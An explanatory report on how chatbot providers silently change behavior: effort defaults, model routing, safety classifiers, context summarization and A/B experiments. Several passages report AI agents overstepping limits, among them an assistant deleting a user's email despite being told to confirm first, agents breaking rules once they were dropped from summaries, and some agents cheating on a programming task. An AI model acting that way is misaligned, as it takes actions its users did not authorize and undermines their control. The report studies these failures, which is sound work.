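When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February 2026, it set the default effort to high. Some users found that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the model at medium effort was slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks, and it avoided the very long waits. On 4 March the company made medium the default for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and explained why in a dialog in the program.

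Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic responded by making the effort setting more visible, with a notice at startup and a selector next to the input box, but most users stayed on medium. On 7 April the company raised the default again, and it now calls the March change "the wrong tradeoff". By 23 April the default was high for most models and "xhigh", a level above high, for the new Opus 4.7.

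The next change, on 26 March, was meant to save time and money when a user returned to an old session. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model can see later why it edited a file or ran a command. The servers save the results of processing earlier text and reuse them from one reply to the next, but these saved results expire after a period of inactivity. If a user had been away for more than an hour, the model would have to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic decided that the software should remove the old reasoning once at that point, so that there was less to process.

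After a session had been idle for an hour, the software removed Claude's older reasoning, and a bug made it do so again on every later turn, leaving only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, even the reasoning for the current task disappeared. Claude could see what it had done but not why, so it repeated itself and chose odd tools. Because the text kept changing, the software also couldn't reuse saved results, which Anthropic believes is why some users complained that they were using up their allowances unusually fast.

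The bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in stale sessions. An unrelated experiment on Anthropic's internal servers made it harder to reproduce, as did a change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers needed more than a week to find the cause, and they fixed it on 10 April. They later gave the faulty code to Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 for review. With access to all the relevant code, only Opus 4.7 found the bug.

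The last change came with the release of Opus 4.7 on 16 April. The new model was wordy, so Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Engineers investigating the complaints later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. In one evaluation, the instruction lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

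Anthropic concluded that the instruction, together with other changes to the prompt, had hurt Claude's programming, though a 3% drop on one unnamed evaluation is modest evidence on its own. The conclusion is plausible because text between tool calls is one of the places where a model works out its next step. The three changes affected Claude Cowork and the Agent SDK, a toolkit for building programs like Claude Code, but not developers who used the API directly.

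### How three changes came to look like one decline

For a programmer who used Opus 4.6 with the default settings throughout, Claude did less reasoning from 4 March. From 26 March, it also lost its earlier reasoning in any session left idle for about as long as a lunch break. The effort setting went back up on 7 April, and the loss of reasoning stopped on 10 April. The programmer then had six normal days before the length limits took effect.

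A user who had set the effort to high and started a new session for each task would have noticed no change until 16 April. If she switched to Opus 4.7 that day, she would probably have blamed the new model, because she could not run it without the length limits for comparison. Someone who first tried Claude Code on 12 April would not have seen the problems that others were complaining about.

When thousands of such people post their impressions, it is hard to tell which symptoms appeared when. Anthropic wrote that the combined effect "looked like broad, inconsistent degradation". The company started investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish the reports from ordinary complaints, and neither its evaluations nor its employees' own use reproduced the problems. Some of those employees were using test versions of Claude Code instead of the public one.

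The three changes were not equally silent:

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Deliberate? | What users could learn at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Yes | A dialog explained it, and the program let them change it back |
| Old reasoning cleared on every turn | 26 March to 10 April | No; the plan was to clear it once | Nothing about the bug, since Anthropic did not know of it |
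| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Yes | Only what they could find by inspecting the prompt that the program sent |

The effort change was announced in a dialog, but users who closed it without reading it missed the notice, and those who did read it could not go back to it a month later. A dated changelog entry would have helped the programmer who started to wonder in late March whether something had changed.

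Anthropic also wrote in the postmortem that it never intentionally degrades its models. This is narrowly true of the effort change, because the models stayed the same and users could still choose high effort. But the company knew from its own tests that the new default was slightly less intelligent, and its deliberate decision gave worse answers to people who never opened the settings. Users may reasonably think a promise about "models" covers the product they pay for.

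The evaluations Anthropic promised in September 2025 had probably helped with part of the problem, since the company could say immediately that its API and servers were working properly, but they did not cover changes in Claude Code itself. Anthropic now promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, to roll out riskier changes gradually, and to have more employees use the public version. It opened an account on X to explain product decisions, and on 23 April it reset all subscribers' usage limits.

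### ChatGPT's thinking time

OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users control over thinking time on 17 September 2025, the day Anthropic published its first postmortem. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, Plus and Business subscribers could choose between Standard and Extended, and Pro subscribers also got Light and Heavy. OpenAI said users had told it that GPT-5 Thinking could take too long, and it made Standard the default for everyone. It disclosed in parentheses, when it announced the change, that Extended had been the default for Plus, so Plus subscribers who left the setting alone now got less thinking than before.

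On 10 January 2026 OpenAI lowered the Standard and Light settings on purpose and Extended by mistake. This reduction was harder to notice because the labels stayed the same. The release notes have several entries for January, including ones about dictation and voice, but none about this change. On 3 February OpenAI made another small cut to Standard. It restored Extended the next day and only then published an account of all three changes.

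The mistake affected the users most likely to care, since they had chosen Extended to get more careful answers. For 25 days their screens showed Extended while ChatGPT used less reasoning effort. An OpenAI employee wrote on Hacker News that week that the company had restored Extended after people pointed out the drop, and he denied that saving money had been a goal.

His denial may well be true, since Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default two months later after similar complaints about waiting. But users' preference for speed is weak evidence that less thinking is better for them, because users notice a 30-second delay but may never find out that a slower answer would have avoided an error about a drug interaction. Anthropic raised its default again after users complained about quality. OpenAI restored only the setting it had lowered by accident, and Standard stayed below its early January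 level.

In the note of 4 February, OpenAI said that it periodically adjusts the default thinking time based on ongoing experiments, and would continue to do so. It also warned that thinking times are not comparable between models, because it tunes each one separately. The notes give no figures for any setting, in seconds or in tokens, so a reader comparing old and new notes could not tell if OpenAI had halved the thinking time behind an unchanged label.

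On 10 June 2026 OpenAI also renamed the settings: Standard became Medium, Extended became High and Heavy became Extra High. It dropped Light. OpenAI published a table of the old and new names, but the table does not show whether each renamed setting still meant the same amount of thinking. In August OpenAI introduced a slider with the updated GPT-5.6 Sol.

By autumn, a single menu choice could set both the model and how much it thought. ChatGPT Work offers "Power" presets, and when GPT-6.1 Terra came out on 26 October, OpenAI noted that some Plus and Pro subscribers might see Terra at Medium in the default presets instead of GPT-6.1 Sol at Light. Two colleagues who kept the defaults could therefore be using different models at different settings, although in this case the menu showed them which.

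## From August 2025: routing to other models and changes to safety filters

Until August 2025, ChatGPT subscribers picked a model from a long menu and presumably got the one they picked. In *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (2025), Goldman quotes William Falcon, head of Lightning AI, who pointed out that outsiders can't know whether GPT-4 already used a router. OpenAI made routing an official part of ChatGPT with GPT-5, launched on 7 August.

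According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, GPT-5 in ChatGPT combined a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them. The choice depended on the type and complexity of the conversation, whether the answer needed tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". When a user reached the usage limit, a mini version of each model took over, so at least four models answered under the name GPT-5.

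OpenAI also kept training the router on new data, including when people switched models by hand, which replies they preferred and how often answers were correct. The same question could therefore go to the fast model one week and to the reasoning model a month later, even if OpenAI had changed neither model. Changelogs are poorly suited to recording these changes, which happen in small steps with no release date.

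The router broke almost immediately. Altman said this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", which fits the design, since hard questions sent to the fast model would get worse answers under the same label. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told Goldman he thought, but could not confirm, that the router sometimes sent parts of one question to different models, which then gave contradictory answers. A simpler explanation for the contradictions is that consecutive messages in one chat went to different models.

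OpenAI introduced the router partly to replace the old menu of models, which Altman called a "very confusing mess". But GPT-4o, which some people had treated as a therapist, friend or romantic partner, disappeared along with the menu. OpenAI said it had repaired the routing and raised usage limits, and MacRumors reported that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o.

Robert Nishihara of the AI company Anyscale saw an advantage in combining several models, because a provider can upgrade one without disturbing the rest. Such an upgrade is also harder to notice, because it affects only the questions that the router sends to the new model.

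### One label, several models

OpenAI planned to merge GPT-5's parts into a single model, but its labels continued to cover more than one:

| Period | Label | Models that could answer |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Fast model, reasoning model, and a mini version of each after the usage limit |
| From March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking, on paid plans | GPT-5.4 Thinking, or GPT-5.4 mini after the usage limit |
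| Mid-2026 | Instant, in the GPT-5.5 generation | GPT-5.5 Instant or GPT-5.5 Thinking |
| From October 2026 | GPT-6 | Sol on most paid plans, Luna on Free and Go, Astra with the Pro reasoning option |

GPT-5.4 mini did not appear in the menu. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, a user who selected Instant might get an answer from Thinking, and the screen might not show that the model had reasoned if it did so only briefly. TechRadar's *ChatGPT might not be using the model you think* compared choosing among the three options left to Plus subscribers (Instant, Thinking and Pro) to requesting a broad style of answer. The GPT-6 label is easier to interpret because the model depends mainly on the subscription, which users know, rather than on how software classifies each message.

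OpenAI can also reduce the number of models behind a label. On 11 December 2025, it stopped switching Free and Go users to a reasoning model automatically and gave them GPT-5.2 Instant by default, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* described this as a quiet removal affecting hundreds of millions of people, although OpenAI had put it in the release notes, where WIRED found it. But GPT-5.2 was released the same day, so free users who began to get weaker answers to hard questions could easily have blamed the new model instead of the missing router.

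Retiring a model can also change which model a user is talking to mid-conversation. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations automatically continued with GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4. In the GPT-5.5 period, OpenAI let workplace administrators redirect automatic reasoning requests to a smaller model.

Users have reported substitutions that none of these rules explains. LyraHalewick, in *GPT-5.5 thinking silently routed to 5.4 for 8 days*, complained that every answer since 29 April 2026 had come from GPT-5.4 Thinking, although GPT-5.5 Thinking was selected. After GPT-5.6 came out, a participant in the forum thread *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* reported finding "gpt-5.5-mini" in ChatGPT's technical data while the label on the reply still read "5.6 Sol used", which would mean the label was wrong. Neither user established the cause, which is at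 least as likely to be a fault as a policy.

### September 2025: sensitive messages go to another model

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that the router would soon also send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI's tests had shown that reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently.

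Later that month, people who had selected GPT-4o or GPT-5 noticed that some replies came from another model. On 27 September a user on X published technical data that named gpt-5-chat-safety, a model OpenAI had not documented. The next day Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed in a statement preserved by Willison (2025) that OpenAI was testing a safety routing system. He said that it might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". The switch was temporary and applied to one message at a time. ChatGPT would name the active model when asked.

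Turley's description was much broader than the example of acute distress in OpenAI's earlier announcement. OpenAI had left room for other uses, but few readers of the announcement would have expected them to include emotional conversation in general.

*Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, by a pseudonymous user, Lex (2025), presents 48 exchanges to show how broad the routing was. In one pair, Lex asked ChatGPT to condense its last reply and got an answer from GPT-5, but the same request went to gpt-5-chat-safety when Lex added "That's amazing" and the chatbot's nickname. Affectionate remarks and questions about the chatbot's persona also triggered the switch.

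The evidence can be disputed, although Lex called it irrefutable. The exchanges came from one person's chats, a language model helped analyze them, and the two requests for a shorter reply came at different points in the conversation, so the added words may not have caused the switch. Still, the technical data showed directly which model answered, and The Decoder reported that other users had confirmed similar results. The router was probably rerouting at least some harmless messages. Users also identified another hidden model, gpt-5-a-t-mini, which appeared to answer messages that might be asking for something illegal.

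Turley's promise that ChatGPT would name the model when asked was a poor substitute for a notice, because users would ask only if they already suspected a switch. The answer could also be wrong. By about 11 October, OpenAI had added a note, "Used GPT-5", to some rerouted replies. In help text quoted by a participant in the forum thread *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*, started by Diana (2025), OpenAI warned that a model's references to itself could be mistaken and called the note the "source of truth". Another participant complained that the note was missing from the mobile app and appeared on a computer only when he hovered over a small icon.

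Diana had started the thread because GPT-4o's fiction seemed flatter from about 9 October. She scored passages from before and after that date on seven qualities, and the total fell from 14 out of 14 to 4. Routing might explain the drop, but she chose and scored the passages herself, and they came from different scenes. She also said that API users had noticed the decline, which a routing system in ChatGPT would not explain.

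OpenAI changed where it routed sensitive messages within days of Turley's statement. From 3 October, those sent to GPT-5 Auto or to a model without reasoning went to the updated GPT-5 Instant, which OpenAI said handled them as well as GPT-5 Thinking. Someone who kept GPT-4o selected could have received answers from GPT-4o, a reasoning model and GPT-5 Instant within a couple of weeks.

Most of the complaints concerned GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. In its current rules for Enterprise and Edu customers, OpenAI warns that older models may still route requests automatically for safety or personal finance features. For those customers, the Instant setting no longer raises the thinking level automatically, except in workspaces with special medical routing. These rules don't show what happens on Free and Plus plans.

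OpenAI's safety systems have meanwhile begun to use more than the latest message. A specially trained model writes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use for a limited time when it detects a serious risk. A question that would look ordinary on its own may get a more cautious answer because of an earlier conversation. According to OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT*, the company also moves eligible accounts to a teenage version of ChatGPT if its software predicts that the user may be under 18, whatever date of birth the user gave. Adults can ask to leave this version by verifying their age.

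### How a threshold changes behavior

Routers of this kind depend on classifiers. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time. The provider sets a threshold, and the software acts on any message whose risk score is above it.

With a lower threshold, the software catches more harmful messages but also flags more harmless ones. Suppose users send 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are harmful:

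| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages flagged | 900 (90%) | 950 (95%) |
| Harmful messages missed | 100 | 50 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 999 (0.1%) | 9,990 (1%) |
| Share of flagged messages that are harmful | 47% | 9% |

Lowering the threshold catches 50 more harmful messages and flags 8,991 more harmless ones, or about 180 for each additional harmful message. The people who sent those 8,991 messages may get a refusal, or an answer from another model, to a request that worked the day before. The provider has changed only the threshold, not the model's weights, the system prompt or the classifier.

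As with the long conversation reminder, there are many false alarms because real cases are rare. The German site heise reported in *ChatGPT* that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly conversations concerned suicide or self-harm. If each of 800 million users had just one conversation a week, that would still be 1.2 million conversations, and a classifier that missed 5% of them would miss 60,000.

A small error rate also adds up over a long chat. If each harmless message had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a 100-message conversation would have about a 10% chance of at least one. At 1%, the chance would be 63%. Real errors are not independent, because a classifier that mistakes affection for distress will do so repeatedly with an affectionate user and may never do so with someone who asks about spreadsheets. After such a change, one group of users would complain loudly while most others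 saw nothing wrong.

Outsiders who noticed more false alarms could not easily tell whether the provider had lowered the threshold or trained a new classifier.

### Codex requests and Grok's images

OpenAI extended this kind of routing to programming in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that classifiers look for suspicious activity and send high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cybersecurity. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small share of requests, but acknowledged that the classifiers might flag legitimate security work or work unrelated to security.

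When the routing started, most users could not see it, because only the latest test version of Codex's command-line program displayed a message when it rerouted a request. OpenAI promised to add the message to its other Codex programs within days. The early checks applied to whole accounts, so a flag could also affect a programmer's unrelated work. OpenAI planned to switch to checking individual requests in most cases.

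One subscriber discovered the switch without being notified. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a Hacker News post, he wrote that Codex worked normally until the afternoon of 12 February, when it became much slower and felt different. He turned on its logs and saw that the model answering was gpt-5.2-2025-12-11. The reason for the switch isn't in the log, but the cyber safeguard is a likely one.

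OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* announced a program that let people doing defensive security work verify their identity to regain or keep access to the stronger model they had selected. The program was needed because the same skills help both attackers and defenders. The Hacker News user later wrote that he was being rerouted again even though he was verified.

False alarms can lead to account warnings as well as weaker answers. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False "Cyber Abuse" Warning Email*, horiyuko157 reported receiving a warning after ordinary work on web pages. A forum reply suggested that an automated system might have mistaken the user's web page editor for misuse, but said only a manual review could confirm the cause. In the API, OpenAI now acts when suspicious cybersecurity activity in a customer's traffic exceeds a defined threshold. Anthropic went further in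 June 2026 by designing one of Claude Fable 5's safeguards so that users would not notice it.

Models can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. GitHub's *Disruption with GPT 5.3 Codex* (2026) reports that the code-hosting company automatically redirected requests for that model on 20 July 2026 while its supplier's systems were returning errors. Much as in February, a programmer would have received answers from a model other than the one selected.

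xAI changed its image filters in January 2026 under much more public pressure. People had been using Grok to make sexualized images of real women and children without their consent, at a rate that researchers put at thousands an hour. On 9 January, as Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune, xAI limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could misuse the tool but did not stop subscribers from doing so.

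On 14 January, X announced that it had added "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The restriction also covered paying subscribers, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). Channels TV's *Musk's Grok Barred From Undressing Images After Global Backlash* (2026) adds that X would block the creation of such images in places where they were illegal, so the result of a request could depend on the user's location.

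The phrase "technological measures" could mean a classifier, a new line in a prompt or further training. A day after the announcement, The Washington Times (2026) noted several reports that people could still use Grok to undress people in existing images. A dated announcement therefore doesn't establish when a filter changed. Someone has to test the filter, or the provider has to report when the change is complete.

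### Routing without a choice

People in acute distress are in a poor position to decide which model should answer them. Someone who has spent weeks confiding in GPT-4o may prefer it because it agrees with her, and would probably turn off a safety router if she could. OpenAI had already withdrawn one version of GPT-4o because it was sycophantic. If another model handles a message about suicide better, there is a good case for using it even when the user has selected something else.

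*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the model its router began switching to in October. It also reports a 65–80% reduction in inadequate replies, which supports the choice of that model. But OpenAI judged the replies by its own standards, and the figure does not measure how people fared after the router switched models mid-conversation. An abrupt change of tone could itself upset someone already distressed.

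Paying users objected that they were not getting the model they had chosen. In *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, Nield quotes one who called the menu "basically UI theater", and compares the experience to watching television with parental controls locked on when no children are around. Users had no setting to turn the routing off. Novelists had a particular complaint, because a classifier may mistake a scene about a character's guilt or trauma for a confession.

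Some users suspected that OpenAI was using safety as an excuse to save money, and pointed out that it charged less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4o in the API. API prices are weak evidence of what a model costs to run. OpenAI also originally planned to send messages to reasoning models, which tend to cost more per answer. It later sent them to GPT-5 Instant instead, which may have saved money, but this doesn't show that saving money was the purpose.

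The strength of the objection depends heavily on the threshold. Overriding everyone's choice is easier to defend if about half of the rerouted messages come from people in danger, as with the higher threshold in the example, than if nine in ten come from people who are fine. Turley's statement gave no figure for how many messages the router moved or how often it was wrong.

OpenAI lets security professionals verify their identity and adults prove their age, so it could also let verified adults opt out of routing for conversations that are merely emotional. Such an exemption would be harder to justify for conversations that show signs of acute distress, because verifying a user's identity or age doesn't show whether they are safe.

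## Dropping and summarizing the earlier parts of long conversations

Even when the same model answers every message, it may not receive the whole conversation. Suppose someone tells ChatGPT about her kidney trouble on Monday and asks about a painkiller in the same chat on Friday. She can still scroll up to Monday's message, but ChatGPT may no longer be sending it to the model.

The software sends the conversation to the model again for each reply, so the input grows until it no longer fits in the context window, which also has to hold the system prompt, tool definitions, memory and the reply. A provider can set a lower limit in its app than the model can handle. According to AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Context Window and Token Limits by Plan* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol accepted 1,050,000 tokens through the API in September 2026 but only 256,000 for ChatGPT Plus subscribers. AI Toolbox, which makes a browser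 extension that shows how full a chat is, says it took its figures from OpenAI's pages.

### Ways to shorten a conversation

The simplest method is truncation, in which the software drops the oldest messages. It takes little computation and is predictable, but people often explain what they want at the start of a conversation, so their instructions are among the first things it drops. Some software keeps the first message and drops messages from the middle instead.

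Summarization, which developers call compaction, replaces the old messages with a summary that a model writes when the conversation nears the limit. A summary can cover everything briefly, but it loses exact wording, and the model has to predict what will matter later. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (Cim, Topcu and colleagues, 2026) notes that summaries become less predictable in length and content as conversations grow. If the software compresses the latest exchanges as heavily as the old ones, a coding agent may have to rediscover what it has just learned.

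With retrieval, which chatbots also use for memory across conversations, the software copies back only the old passages that seem relevant. The search can miss a connection, so a question about a painkiller may not bring back an earlier remark about kidneys.

The software can also keep the messages and clear only bulky material, such as web pages and files that tools have returned. The model loses the details but can often fetch them again. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic that clearing old tool results improved performance on an internal search test by 29%. Clearing the model's old reasoning is riskier because the reasons for earlier decisions may not be recorded anywhere else, as users of Claude Code found in March 2026.

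### How a longer prompt shortens the conversation

Suppose a chatbot has a context window of 32,000 tokens, the size that the subscription-comparison site SubChoice listed for ChatGPT Plus in March 2026. If the system prompt, tool definitions and memory take up 6,000 tokens and the software reserves 4,000 for the reply, 22,000 are left for the conversation. A conversation of 40,000 tokens would then lose its first 18,000.

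The provider then adds 2,000 tokens of tool instructions and, a month later, a memory feature that inserts a 2,000-token profile:

| | Prompt, tools and memory | Reserved for the reply | Room for the conversation | Dropped from a 40,000-token conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 6,000 | 4,000 | 22,000 | 18,000 |
| With longer tool instructions | 8,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| With the memory feature too | 10,000 | 4,000 | 18,000 | 22,000 |

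If messages average 200 tokens, the model used to receive the last 110 and now receives the last 90. If a user mentioned an allergy 100 messages ago, the model would no longer receive that message. The provider might have announced the memory feature, but its plan table would still list the window as 32,000 tokens.

OpenAI warns in a footnote to the plan table in *Pricing* that system instructions, tools, personality, memories and reasoning share the context window with the conversation, and that the space for user input "may change dynamically". Its estimates also suggest that these other uses take up much of a small window, since doubling the window from 27,000 to 54,000 tokens more than triples the room for input, from about 12 pages to about 40.

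### Windows and notices in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

ChatGPT's window depends on the subscription and on whether the model reasons before answering. These are the figures that AI Toolbox copied on 9 September 2026:

| ChatGPT plan | Window for instant models, tokens | Window for reasoning models, tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 27,000 | Varies |
| Go, Plus and Business | 54,000 | 256,000 |
| Enterprise | 128,000 | 256,000 |
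| Pro | 128,000 | 400,000 |

A Plus subscriber who switches from a reasoning model to an instant one halfway through a 150,000-token conversation could therefore lose about two-thirds of it. The windows also change over time. SubChoice's *Context window guide*, written when GPT-5.2 was current, lists a window of only 16,000 tokens for the free plan. Subscribers may not know where to look for such changes, since OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* covers the models and limits for each plan but gives no window sizes.

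According to AI Toolbox, as of September ChatGPT usually dropped the oldest messages without notice, and sometimes blocked further messages because the conversation had reached its maximum length. By early November, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* described a clearer warning, in which a chat can display "Context window full" and may offer to continue in a new chat with a summary. OpenAI cautions that the summary may leave out an earlier instruction or the exact wording of a message. The company does not say whether ChatGPT can still drop messages before the notice appears.

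Claude's chats used to stop with an error when they reached the maximum length. Since late 2025, Claude has instead summarized earlier messages automatically for paying users who have code execution turned on. limitededitionjonathan, in *Ultimate Guide*, welcomed the change because people no longer had to write emergency summaries to carry into a new chat. But the summarizing is easier to miss than the old error, because the only sign of it is a brief message that Claude is "organizing its thoughts". Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* explains what the message means but describes no way to read the summary. Anthropic keeps the full chat history so that Claude can refer back to it.

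According to the same help page, Claude's newest models had a window of one million tokens in paid chats in November 2026. Several older ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, had 500,000, and models the page did not list had 200,000. Summarizing can begin before the window is full. In Claude Cowork, Claude Sonnet 5 has a million-token window, but the software summarizes the conversation at 500,000 tokens.

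SubChoice lists a context window of up to one million tokens for Gemini on the Google AI Pro plan. That is roughly 750,000 English words, so an ordinary chat would seldom fill the window.

### What summaries leave out

In February 2026, an alignment director at Meta reported that OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, had started deleting her email even though she had told it to confirm before acting. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar situation in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to suggest emails to delete and told it "don't act until I tell you to." Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the software summarized it, and a scripted message told the agent to continue but did not authorize any deletions.

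In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before the summary, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them. The instruction was missing from 75 of the summaries. The agent deleted emails in 28 of those sessions, compared with 2 of the 25 in which the summary included the instruction. When the researchers repeated the instruction in the user's next message, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. The summaries may have caused some of these deletions by changing the description of the task. For example, one summary described the request for suggestions as a task of deleting promotional and spam emails.

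Wang and colleagues tested how well different methods of shortening conversations preserved 15 instructions in conversations of about 100,000 tokens. On average, the methods preserved 17% of the instructions. Keeping just the last five turns preserved almost none of the instructions given at the start. But in tool-using sessions of only 10,000 tokens, some summaries preserved about 90%.

The 17% figure is probably too pessimistic for an ordinary chat. Most of the models were small, and the researchers made each long chat by joining an average of 128 separate ChatGPT conversations. A model summarizing such a text could reasonably treat an instruction from the first conversation as outdated. But in a separate test with real instructions from software projects, no method preserved more than 28.6%.

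Salle and colleagues found much better retention in 44 real programming sessions with Claude Code, where 81% of 269 user instructions survived the next summary. The summaries omitted 6.2% of requests for particular features, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. The researchers suspect that a model writing a summary mainly includes what it needs to continue the task. It can continue without a rule against touching a certain file, but it may then change that file.

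The researchers also asked agents to recreate existing programs under three rules: no copying, no internet access and no building on the original program. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule and the tenth omitted about two, even though the summary prompt asked for constraints to be kept. Each summary drew on the previous one, so a lost rule was unlikely to return. Some agents cheated, but the cheating began before the first summary, so these omissions do not explain it.

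Summarizing earlier had little effect on how well Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did their tasks, probably because the agents' work was saved in files they could reread. A conversation about someone's health has no such files. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with earlier summarizing. On tests of reproducing research papers, it scored 38% when the software summarized at 160,000 tokens and about 60% when it summarized at 260,000 or later.

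*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether models would break a rule after the conversation was summarized. Each of seven models received a rule, did unrelated work, and then was asked to do something that would break the rule. The models never broke the rule while it was still in the conversation, but they broke it 30% of the time after a summary. Five of the nine rules were ones a company might set, such as sending email only to colleagues, and violations of these rose from zero to 50%. The other four were safety norms that models often follow without being told, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, and violations of these rose by only 6 percentage points.

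These experiments tested instructions, not facts about users. But a user's kidney trouble is like a company's email rule in that the model cannot have learned about either from training. If a summary omits the kidney trouble, the model may still recommend caution with medicines in general but miss the reason this person needs to avoid a particular one.

Chen deliberately kept his summaries short. When he cut the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Results also depended on which model wrote the summary. GLM-5.1 broke company-style rules in 7% of trials when it continued from its own summaries and in 53% when it continued from DeepSeek's, with only 15 trials of each. Salle and colleagues found that using Claude Haiku 4.5 to write the summaries cut GPT-5.4's score on the research tests from 59% to 43%.

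A provider could make a chatbot less reliable in long conversations by switching to a cheaper model for the summaries. The model that answers would stay the same, so the model name on the screen would still be correct.

Providers could prevent much of this loss by storing standing instructions separately. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and save any such instructions to a list, which the software added after the summary. The list preserved over 90% of the instructions. On two-choice questions, the model that continued the conversation then chose the answer that followed the instructions 93–96% of the time, up from about 54%, which is little better than guessing.

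### When long conversations go wrong with nothing removed

A chatbot can also get worse during a long conversation even if the software has not shortened it. Salle and colleagues cite two studies of this. Liu and colleagues (2024) found that models make poor use of information in the middle of a long input, and Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) found that performance falls as the input grows, even when it contains the relevant information. In a 2026 study by Gamage, cited by Chen, agents became less likely to obey prohibitions as the conversation went on.

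To separate the two causes, Chen gave GLM-5.1 a full conversation of 5,900 tokens with the rule still in it, and the model never broke the rule. When he gave it a summary that omitted the rule, the model broke the rule 60% of the time. Restoring the rule to the same summary reduced violations to zero. This is good evidence that deleting the rule caused the failures in his experiment, but it provides little evidence about much longer conversations, since 5,900 tokens would easily fit even in the context window of ChatGPT's free tier.

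In August 2025, after a lawsuit over the suicide of a teenager who had talked with ChatGPT at length, OpenAI said that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows longer (quoted in the press report *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*). For example, OpenAI said, a chatbot might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

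In that explanation, OpenAI blamed the length of the exchange and did not mention dropped or summarized messages. The training can't degrade during a conversation, because the model's weights stay the same, so OpenAI presumably meant that the training influences the replies less as other text accumulates. Shortening the conversation could make the problem worse if the software removed the message in which a person first mentioned suicide, but OpenAI's statement is not evidence that this happened.

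The "safety summaries" that OpenAI described in May 2026 could help with either cause, because they show the model earlier warning signs again. Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time* reports that in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 39% in cases involving suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases involving harm to others.

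## 2026: experiments shown to some users and not to others

Two people on the same plan, with the same model selected and nothing in memory, can still be using different versions of a chatbot, because providers run A/B experiments before deciding whether to release a change to everyone.

### How an experiment runs

A provider can test whether its chatbot should end each reply with a question by adding a flag, a named setting that the software checks while it prepares a reply. If the flag is on for an account, the software adds a sentence to the system prompt telling the model to end with a question. A flag could also select another model, add a tool or lower the default reasoning effort.

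The software chooses at random which users get the change. Typically, it scrambles the account number and the experiment's name together into a number from 0 to 99, and turns the flag on if that number is below, say, 5. Each user then gets the same version on every visit, and each experiment divides users independently of the others. Apart from the flag, the groups differ only by chance, so if their results differ by more than chance would explain, the provider can attribute the difference to the flag.

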